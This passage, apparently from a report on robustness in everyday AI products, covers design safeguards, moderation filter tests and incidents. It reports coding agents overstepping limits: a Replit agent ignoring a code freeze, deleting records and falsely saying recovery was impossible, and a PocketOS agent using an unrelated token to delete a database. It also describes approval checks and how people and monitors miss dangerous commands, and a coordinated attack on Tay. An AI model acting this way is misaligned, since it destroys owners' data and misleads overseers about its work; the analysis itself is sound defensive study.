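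MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group behind the study, also told experts to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible, rather than adding them together. A product that did moderate damage to property, privacy and fair treatment would score no higher than one that did the same level of damage to property alone.

In another respect, the scoring favored frequent, moderate harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that a risk's expected severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A risk certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) scores 3. So does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophic harm (level 5). Yet the first would cost at most $100 million, and the second at least $50 billion on average. Although the scale shrinks the gap between moderate and extreme losses,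 lack of robustness still ranked outside the top five. That counts against treating it as one of the gravest AI risks, but a company can have good reason to fix a fault that is nowhere near catastrophic.

Large companies seldom mention the risk in public. In their later study, Saeri and colleagues examined documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected mostly in early 2026. Of the 100 largest, 18% acknowledged capability and robustness risks. The researchers estimated that 3.6% of the 1,000 largest did so. By comparison, 41% of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination risks. Among the top 100, 31% of companies in sectors that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to capability and robustness risks acknowledged them, compared with 8% in moderately vulnerable sectors.

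A company may manage a risk without writing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk the measure was for. An outsider could not tell from documents like these whether a retailer had ever tested its returns system against fraudsters.

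## The case for making the whole product tolerate model errors

Even when testing misses the rarest faults, a product's makers can limit the damage those faults do. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the textbook that contains *Safety*, advises designers to treat every machine-learned model as an unreliable component, because any output may be wrong for reasons nobody can foresee. Designers then build the rest of the product so that a wrong output does little harm, much as the relief valve protects a gas tank with thin walls.

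A rough formula shows what this view adds. A product's expected yearly loss is

N × p × q × c

where N is the number of uses, p is the share in which the model errs, q is the share of those errors that get past the product's protections, and c is the average cost of each one that does. A better model lowers p, while product design lowers q and c. For accidental errors, halving any of the three halves the loss, so the makers should work on whichever is cheapest to reduce. An attacker who repeats a phrase that fools the model can push p close to 1 for those messages, but a payment system that refuses any refund above $200 still limits c.

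### What each measure prevents

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, answer questions and issue refunds. The simplest protection is to give the agent only the permissions its job requires. If it can open only the logged-in customer's records, no message can make it look up another customer's address.

Isolation keeps an error in one part of a product from damaging the others. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions a US Navy ship where a data entry made a database program divide by zero. The error spread and crashed a central control component, and the ship needed a three-hour reboot. A model's errors usually spread as bad data. If the shop's stock system counts every refunded item as returned, a mistaken refund also adds a pair of shoes that the warehouse doesn't have. The shop can prevent this by changing the stock count only when a worker scans the parcel.

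Guardrails are checks outside the model that block or flag unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. Many are a few lines of ordinary code, such as a rule against refunding more than the customer paid, though a second model can also do the checking. A coded rule catches only the errors its author anticipated.

Independent error detection means checking the effects of a model's decisions instead. In the textbook's example, a model sets a train's speed, and a separate controller brakes if a motion sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve. The shop could compare each week's refunds with the returned parcels, which would expose mistaken refunds even if the conversations looked normal. If they didn't match, the agent could keep answering questions while staff took over the refunds.

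Redundancy, where several components do the same job so that one can cover for another, works well for hardware because parts tend to break at different times. It helps less with models, because two copies usually make the same mistake on the same input, and separately trained models often share weaknesses if they learned from the same data. A different kind of evidence helps more. For example, an online shop can check a customer's claim that a parcel never came against the courier's tracking record.

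Human approval stops errors that a person can recognise before the agent acts. Reversible actions can be corrected afterwards. For example, the shop might hold each refund overnight so that staff can cancel a mistaken one before the money leaves. A route for complaints matters most for wrong refusals, because they cost the shop nothing at first and its own checks may never detect them.

Staged release limits how many people a new fault affects. If the shop first gives a new version to 1% of its customers, a fault that would have affected 200 people a day affects about two, although the shop may take longer to notice it. Anthropic released auto mode, an automated safety check for its coding agent Claude Code, in stages. According to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a preview for customers on one plan began on 24 March and the general release was on 10 July. The company made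 the check the default for several plans in August.

### A hazard analysis for the refund agent

The shop can use failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in aviation and medical devices, to decide where these measures are worth having. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, work out the consequences, and choose countermeasures. *Safety* says rough grades of likelihood and severity are enough for most purposes. The table below is an invented example for a shop that handles 1,000 refund requests a day, worth $40 each on average. The likelihoods are guesses for an agent with no countermeasures.

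| Failure | Consequence | Likelihood | Severity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent grants a refund that the shop's rules forbid | Shop loses about $40 | Likely | Mild | Code checks the date, item and amount before paying |
| Agent refuses a valid refund | Customer loses about $40 | Likely | Mild | Customers can appeal to staff, who also review a sample of refusals |
| Agent misstates the returns policy | Customer misses the deadline, or the shop honours a wrong one | Likely | Mild | Software adds the official policy text to the reply |
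| Agent repeats a refund after a lost connection | Shop loses about $40 | Unlikely | Mild | Payment system accepts one refund per item |
| Someone publishes a phrase that makes the agent approve any refund | Thousands of false claims in a day | Unlikely | Severe | Refunds go only to the card that paid, with a daily limit on the total |
| Agent shows a customer somebody else's address | Loss of privacy, possibly danger | Unlikely | Very severe | Agent can open only the logged-in customer's records |

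Some evidence supports grading the first three failures as likely. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as chatbots for 30 invented companies, each with its own rules. Five models made errors in 2% to 4% of cases when a request involved one rule, and in 16% to 49% when one reply had to satisfy several of the same rules. Most models had particular trouble with rules that require a step to come first, such as confirming something before giving an answer. GPT-5.5, which made the fewest errors overall, mishandled 18% of those requests.

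Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose this weakness and had another model grade the replies, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use. But they also examined 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots in real use. About half (48%) involved more than one rule, and errors were about three times as likely in those cases as in the rest. A refund request, for example, can easily involve a deadline, an exception for faulty goods and an identity check.

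If the published phrase led to 5,000 false claims at $40 each, the shop would lose $200,000. A shop that normally refunds less than $20,000 a day could have its payment system stop refunds at $30,000, which would limit the day's loss to that amount. But once refunds reached the limit, honest customers would have to wait too, and a malicious person could trigger it on purpose. Sending refunds only to the card used to buy the item is better still, because people who never bought anything couldn't profit from the phrase, although real customers could still use it to get goods for free. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, argues that removing a hazard by design is better than controlling it, and that AI research and development give this too little attention.

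A list of component failures can miss harm that occurs when every component works. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email includes details of the appointment. Doshi and colleagues look for such cases using STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, by first identifying the people affected and what each could lose, and then asking which system behaviour would cause that loss.

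They turn the answers into rules that software outside the model enforces before each action. The software always blocks some actions, such as emailing private details to people who aren't invited to the event, and requires others, such as telling every attendee about a change. Safe actions go ahead automatically, and doubtful ones need the user's confirmation. Doshi and colleagues then used a program to search possible sequences of actions, up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

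This guarantee applies to a formal model of the agent and depends on correct labels for private data, so it would fail if a tool marked the appointment as public. Doshi and colleagues accept that the agent will be less flexible. They recommend the approach for agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general assistant.

### How much moderation filters catch

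Many companies rely on a ready-made filter that scans messages for harmful content. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested whether such filters would have prevented real incidents. They collected 68 publicly reported conversations in which a chatbot's behaviour had harmed the company deploying it, or could have. They wrote a corrected version of each, and then ran both sets through ten moderation systems and three general language models acting as judges. Four of the results were:

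| System | Harmful conversations caught | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 of 68 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61 of 68 (90%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

*RealHarm* reports false-positive rates of 3% for Azure, 40% for LLM Guard and 8% for GPT-4o, but these are the share of each system's alarms that were false, not the share of harmless conversations it flagged. For example, 35 of LLM Guard's 87 alarms were false, which is 40%, but it wrongly flagged about half of the harmless conversations.

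GPT-4o had some advantages. Its instructions listed the hazard categories that Le Jeune and colleagues had drawn from these same incidents, and it could read whole conversations, which most of the filters could not. It had also written the first drafts of the corrected replies, which the researchers then edited. The sample is small, and newer models have replaced those tested.

Even a judge this accurate could overwhelm a company's staff with false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in 10,000 conversations the judge would catch nine of the ten harmful ones and wrongly flag about 730 others. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, because the corrected conversations still contain the users' original provocative questions, while most customers ask routine ones, such as where their parcel is.

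Generic filters miss false statements because the wording alone doesn't show that they are false. "You can return shoes within 90 days" looks as harmless as "You can return shoes within 30 days", and only the shop's policy shows which is true. False or invented information was the most common hazard in the incidents Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed.

General content filters can also miss violations of a company's own rules. *BARRED* (2026), which describes a way to train custom guardrails, uses the example of a rule that a chatbot must never disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees. A filter for hate and violence is not designed to block coordinates. Similarly, whether a chatbot may offer a customer 20% off depends on the shop's policy.

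Sometimes even the company's written rules are not enough. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look proper but break a policy because of a fact the agent can't see. For instance, an agent might issue a refund without knowing that the fraud team froze the account that morning. In Wu and Gong's tests, a check that had access to such facts did substantially better than a filter that read only the content. They describe the test conditions as favourable, and a shop would have to keep the facts up to date.

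*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that one rule-based guardrail caught 69% of violations, and that 73% of its blocks were correct. The test set was deliberately difficult, so the guardrail's performance on ordinary traffic is unknown. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that a company can't tell whether blocks are correct just by counting them. If a filter blocks 2% of replies, those blocks could all be correct or all be wrong, so somebody has to check a sample.

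Anthropic's check for its coding agent uses more information, because it compares each command with the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The check doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action. A false alarm usually causes just one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

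### Approval turns into habit

Human approval works only while people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

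Anthropic sells the product and had reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. In real use, people approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those are probably harmless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay attention when questions are larger and less frequent. The shop's staff would probably stop reading refund requests if they had to approve all 1,000 a day, but they could read the 20 largest carefully.

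The experiment also shows how little a second protection can add. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Safety engineers often picture protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* objects that this model assumes failures are random. In this experiment, the commands that got past the check were also harder than average for people to spot.

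Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on reviewers being careful, and most of the testers were not.

### Faulty checks and permanent harm

Every added check can also fail. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, recall that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The shop would have a similar problem if its courier's records said that a parcel had come back and its warehouse records said that it hadn't. Checks also take time. In the tests reported by *Persona Guardrail*, at least 90% of checks finished within a tenth of a second, but the slowest 1% took longer once a single processor was receiving 30 requests a second. A customer waiting for a reply would hardly notice, but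 the delays would add up for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

Protections can also weaken while nothing goes wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how a good safety record makes organisations complacent, so that daily practice slowly departs from the written procedure. After six months without incident, the shop's manager might raise the daily refund limit to $300,000 because the old limit kept delaying refunds after Christmas. The new one would be too high to stop the attack the limit was meant for.

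According to Williams and Yampolskiy, whether people can step in before an error does harm depends on how long it takes to have an effect, how visible the warning signs are, how closely someone is watching, and whether that person can correct it. People may be able to stop a mistaken refund if it is held overnight, but not the leak of an address, because the harm is done when the customer reads it. The shop has to prevent such errors, which is why the last row of the table limits what the agent can open.

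Harm from model errors is hardest to prevent when the product only gives advice. If a chatbot tells someone they can safely ignore a tax letter, there is no payment system behind it to block the action. The maker can add filters, link to sources or send some questions to a person, but filters are weakest at catching false statements. For these products, improving the model may be the best use of the money, and the argument for designing around its errors is weaker than for agents that move money or files.

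### Resilience outside the product

Some protection has to come from the people and institutions around the product. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences against AI risks. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, would be only one of them. They describe resilience as "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central.

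Kapoor and colleagues mean the resilience of society as a whole, a much larger matter than a shop's refund limit, but part of their reasoning also applies to the shop. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences can't depend entirely on aligning models or restricting access to them. The shop can't control the model that a fraudster uses to write 5,000 believable complaints, however reliable its own agent is. But it can wait for the returned parcel before refunding the customer, and the card company can investigate customers who dispute every purchase.

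Resilience may not stay neglected for long. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to making society more resilient to AI. UK searches for "AI resilience" also rose by 4,500% in a year. Neither figure measures how many makers of ordinary products have limited what their agents can spend.

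## Lost data, damaged property and lost money

How much robustness work ordinary products need depends partly on how much damage they already do. The clearest cases involve coding agents, because a deleted database is easy to recognise and its owner can often find out which command deleted it. Several owners published detailed accounts in 2025 and 2026, and in two cases a company whose service had made the deletion possible also replied publicly.

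### Replit: one database for tests and customers

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with it. The agent had access to the production database, which holds real data. According to SaaStr, Replit used a single database for both testing and live use, while Lemkin had assumed there were two.

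Lemkin ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back, as the engineer Vanlightly recounts. A customer who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data.

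Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). The company began automatically separating test and live databases, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records even if the agent had behaved the same way. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a real code freeze.

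### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Another company made the tool, and a third, Railway, hosted the data.

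Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Some login details didn't match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It needed a token to do this, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

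One command deleted the live database and its backups, because Railway stored both in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings they could no longer see. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

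Crane wrote this account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it would recover the data. Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, still mentions "significant data loss".

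Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab replied that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest scope, but conceded that Railway's setup process made that the easy choice. None of the three scopes restricts a token to one kind of operation, so even a narrower token for managing domains might have been able to delete a volume.

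They disagree less about the lack of a way to undo the deletion. Railway gave customers who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to reverse it, but carried out the same request from a program immediately. It has since applied the same delay to both. If it had done so a week earlier, Crane could have reversed the deletion as soon as somebody noticed it.

Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model on sale and had given it written rules against destructive commands. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion is much better evidence that written rules do not stop an agent that holds a working token.

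### Two test jobs that reached live data

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on a developer's Reddit post, describes a similar mistake in July 2026. The developer was reworking a personal website that compared software tools. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems without asking.

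The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The command reset all 22 tables, and the site lost its user data, reviews and nearly 130 entries on tools. The command didn't recreate two of the tables because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them. Within minutes the agent stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild and refill the site.

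The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" would have let it through, and a tired person might have approved it too. A read-only login would have prevented the reset, and using a separate test database would have kept the real data safe.

The loss in September 2026 was worse. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-option data, and most of the work went well. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that, while rebuilding a testing environment, the agent came across junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

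TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the total as 48,218 files in 103 seconds. That is about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to have done much about it. The agent also wrecked the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code, and the history could not be recovered. Other developers on Reddit criticised the owner for keeping no copy on another machine. Both reports go back to a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are hard to check.

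Home users describe permanent losses too. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing 700 gigabytes from the whole drive after asking the company's coding agent to clear unnecessary files from a project folder. Another user in the thread reported losing about 240 gigabytes. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, blames the company's Antigravity tool for erasing decades of photographs and financial records that had no online copy.

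Recovery software may not restore files that an AI agent deletes. The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog, describes an agent's deletion script that ran for four minutes on a solid-state drive. The drive erased the freed space as the script ran, so recovery tools found the file names but only zeros where the contents had been.

### A television season lost without AI

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed its reality show *The Challenge* a month before the premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by the newspaper *Aftonbladet*'s unnamed sources that the production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent deleted the finished edit, which had taken many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown.

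*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the season by mistake, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again for 2027. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, attributes the deletion to an agent, although the article includes TV4's finding.

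TV4 has an interest in how its mishap looks, but the evidence against its version comes from anonymous sources, so the incident should not be counted as an AI accident unless better evidence appears. It is still a useful comparison, because a human error and a bad backup did the same kind of damage as the coding agents. Cloud companies have also deleted customers' data with no AI agent involved. Google Cloud deleted data belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, whose members could not see their balances for weeks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* credits the fund with keeping backups elsewhere.

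### Better models or better backups

Each of the four agent accidents had at least two possible remedies, one in the model and one outside it:

| Case | What a better model would have done | What would have worked with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Obeyed the code freeze | Separate test and live databases |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Asked before deleting anything | Delayed deletion, or backups stored elsewhere |
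| Personal website, July 2026 | Checked which database it was about to empty | Read-only access, or a separate test database |
| Stock-options project, September 2026 | Recognised the links | Access to the test folder only, or a copy on another machine |
| Television season, October 2026 | Nothing, on TV4's account | A working backup |

The remedies in the last column are old, mostly cheap, and don't require anyone to predict the mistake. A copy of the data on another machine helps whether an agent misreads a link, an employee clicks the wrong folder or a disk breaks. The model remedies are different for every case, and a customer can't buy them separately. Crane had already chosen the most capable model available and still lost the database.

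But having a backup was not enough in several of these cases. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as the data, and TV4's backup failed when it was needed. Replit's backup worked, but the agent reported that there wasn't one. The practical advice for a small company is to keep a copy that the agent's login can't reach, and to try restoring from it before an accident.

Recovery also doesn't undo all the harm. PocketOS eventually got its records back, but too late to help the customers standing in rental offices that Saturday. A backup helps only people who have one, whereas a better model would reduce accidents for everyone who uses it, including the student with 700 gigabytes on one laptop. This is the best reason in these cases to improve the model as well, and it applies most to products that companies sell to people with no technical staff.

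### Runaway bills and Zillow's houses

Agents can lose money without deleting anything. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data-security company Cyera, counted 19 incidents of financial harm. In one, a coding agent kept retrying a task and ran up $4,200 in charges in three hours. In another, a program stuck in a loop made 2.3 million paid requests over a weekend and cost its owner $47,000. A spending limit would have stopped both, whatever the model did.

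The largest well-documented loss is older and involves no language model. The American property website Zillow used to buy homes, make light repairs and resell them. To set its offers, it had to forecast each home's resale price three to six months ahead. House prices rose very fast in the first half of 2021, then more slowly. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032.

In its letter to shareholders that November, Zillow recorded a $304 million write-down because it had paid more for homes than it expected to sell them for. It closed its home-buying business and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. For the full year, Zillow reported a pre-tax loss of $881 million in that segment. Nobody was in physical danger, and no regulator would have called the pricing system safety-critical.

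This is distribution shift, the problem of the winter recommender still running in July, at a much higher price. It also weakens Varshney and Alemzadeh's case for judging high-volume products by their average performance. Averages are reassuring only if the errors are mostly independent. Suppose a company misjudges the value of each of 10,000 homes by about $30,000. If the errors are independent, overpayments and bargains largely cancel, and the typical error in the total is

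$30,000 × √10,000 = $3 million

If the whole market turns and every error goes the same way, it is

$30,000 × 10,000 = $300 million

Buying more homes makes the first problem relatively smaller, but does nothing to dilute the second.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, concluded that home prices were too unpredictable for the business to be safe, and said that the company's forecasts had been too high at some times and too low at others. A model built for the worst case, like the farm lender's model B, would have led Zillow to make lower offers and buy fewer homes. Zillow could have achieved much of this with a simple rule against buying more homes until it had sold most of the ones it owned. Either choice would have slowed Zillow's growth at a time when it was trying to expand.

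### Damage to physical things

There is little good evidence of ordinary AI products breaking or burning people's property. Halamish and Tokarev count 30 incidents of "service and physical disruption", but their examples are cloud outages, robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers, and navigation errors that sent vehicles into hazards. None involves household damage, and robotaxis are safety-critical.

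The most familiar household example is a robot vacuum cleaner that runs over a dog's mess and spreads it across the carpet. In 2021 iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, released a model with a camera trained to recognise pet waste, and promised to replace machines that failed to avoid it. This is robustness work on a rare input in an ordinary product. There are fewer documented examples involving delivery robots. One made by Kiwi caught fire at the University of California, Berkeley, in December 2018, but the company blamed an employee who had fitted a defective battery.

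The shortage of cases may mean that property damage is rare, or that few people report damage such as a ruined carpet to AI incident databases. Most ordinary products also have no moving parts. For now, most evidence of material loss concerns data and money.

### Accidents without a count of uses

All these cases are anecdotes, but Halamish and Tokarev have counted such incidents. They collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 incidents in which an agent harmed an organisation without any attacker. Of these, 65 involved deleted data or code.

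The tally is useful for finding cases but too rough to support a statistic. Its categories add up to 218, not 188, with no explanation for the difference. It lists three separate bills of exactly $47,000, which could be one story repeated. It also lists some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although reports a month earlier had described a full recovery. One entry, a GPT-5 trading agent that lost 62% of its money in 17 days, appears to come from Alpha Arena, a public contest in which the organisers gave each model $10,000 to trade. Cyera sells data protection, so it has a commercial interest in the size of the problem.

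A perfect tally would still not show how often agents cause accidents. The number of public reports is roughly

reports = N × p × r

where N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that a task ends in an accident, and r is the share of accidents that become public. Halamish and Tokarev know only the left-hand side. They think that r is small, because companies prefer to keep quiet. They also found just 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. In other words, N was growing fast.

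The number of reports can therefore rise even as agents become safer. If monthly reports rise from 5 to 20 while tasks rise from 10 million to 100 million, reported accidents fall from one in 2 million tasks to one in 5 million. Someone deciding whether to use an agent should care about the lower rate. An insurer or a regulator would also care that there are four times as many victims.

Surveys of organisations don't measure how often AI agents cause accidents per task. Claw Times reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 65% of organisations had at least one security incident caused by AI agents within a year, with financial losses among the consequences for 35%. A company that had one accident in ten million tasks counts the same as a company that had one in ten. Anthropic's study of agent actions counts individual uses, but the irreversible actions it reports are not necessarily accidents,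 so it gives no accident rate either.

A fair comparison would also need the rate for people doing the same work, which isn't zero, as the television season shows. Hosting companies may be best placed to find both rates. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours. If it can tell which deletions were made by agents and which by people, it could publish the share that customers reversed for each group.

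## Damage to the reputation of the companies that deploy AI

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure than lost data, but companies worried about it well before the current chatbots existed. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) cites a 2017 survey in which 78% of chief marketing officers were concerned that algorithm errors threatened their brands. If bad publicity is expensive, companies have a reason to pay for robustness work even if they disregard its benefits to the public.

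### What happened after 68 chatbot failures

To test moderation filters on real conversations that had gone wrong, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and from other sources. They kept the 68 that involved text-based systems and for which the exact conversation, or a large part of it, was public and credible. They considered only harm to the company that deployed the chatbot, not harm to users or society. If an incident harmed the company in several ways, they recorded only the most serious harm.

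| | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Main harm to the company | Reputation 87%, legal liability about 10%, financial loss two cases |
| Change to the product | None 69%, patch 19%, shutdown 12% |
| Cause | Flaw in the model 76%, deliberate abuse 15%, technical fault 9% |

About a fifth of the reputational cases were severe, and in many of those the company took the chatbot offline. Cases at the parcel firm DPD and a Chevrolet dealership were among these. In about a tenth of all cases, a user pushed the chatbot into breaking its instructions. These incidents tended to hurt the company more than those in which the chatbot lost track of the conversation, which were about as common.

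These figures show which AI errors make the news, but they are a poor guide to which errors cost companies most. The sample includes only incidents in which somebody published the conversation, so nearly all of them involved some bad publicity. A pricing tool that undercharges for a month would be left out because it produces no conversation to publish. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this bias and advise against treating so small a sample as a quantitative benchmark.

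They also graded reputational damage largely by press coverage, and nobody measured how many customers left. An incident counted as high severity if, for example, major international media covered it. Low-severity incidents caused no immediate disruption or damage to reputation, and included complaints the company ignored.

The 69% that led to no change is uncertain too. It may be too high, because a company can repair a chatbot without announcing it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses reported in thousands of incident records and warns that a reported response may be no more than a promise, so the figure could also be too low.

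### Tay: a coordinated attack

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the preparation, which included filters, stress tests and studies with varied groups of users. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that about 40 million people used in China.

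Within 24 hours of Tay's launch, a group of users worked together to exploit a weakness in it. Tay began by parroting what people wrote to it, then produced racially and politically charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In one exchange that Le Jeune and colleagues reproduce, a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay offline, apologised, and accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack.

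Microsoft had learned very little from forty million mostly friendly users about how a few hostile ones would behave. A staged release might not have helped much either. It catches accidental faults well, because a small group of ordinary users will run into many of them, but attackers may not be in the first group, or may wait until the audience is larger. Microsoft concluded that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. OpenAI later made a similar argument for iterative deployment. In Tay's case, part of the harm from those mistakes fell on the people who read its posts.

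### Air Canada: a small error and a long refusal

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week.

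Air Canada admitted in February 2023 that its chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and the customer could not agree on a refund. A year later, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

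The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests, because the chatbot may not have used AI, as the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution*. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and a hand-written script with an outdated rule could have produced the same answer.

The Air Canada dispute is better evidence of how a minor error can become an international story. It was over roughly C$650, yet *Business Law Today* cites coverage of it in the *Washington Post*. Much of the interest surely came from the airline's defence, which it would not have needed if it had paid a refund in February 2023. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication that sorts companies' responses into denying responsibility, playing it down, and rebuilding trust through apology or compensation. They argue that denial protects a company's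 reputation without removing the hazard, but in Air Canada's case it doesn't seem to have protected the reputation.

### Replit: a customer with an audience

Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's records in July 2025 became public even though no attacker was involved and no tribunal ruled on it. Lemkin had founded a community for software businesses, whose members were potential Replit customers. Replit's chief executive responded publicly, and the company changed the product.

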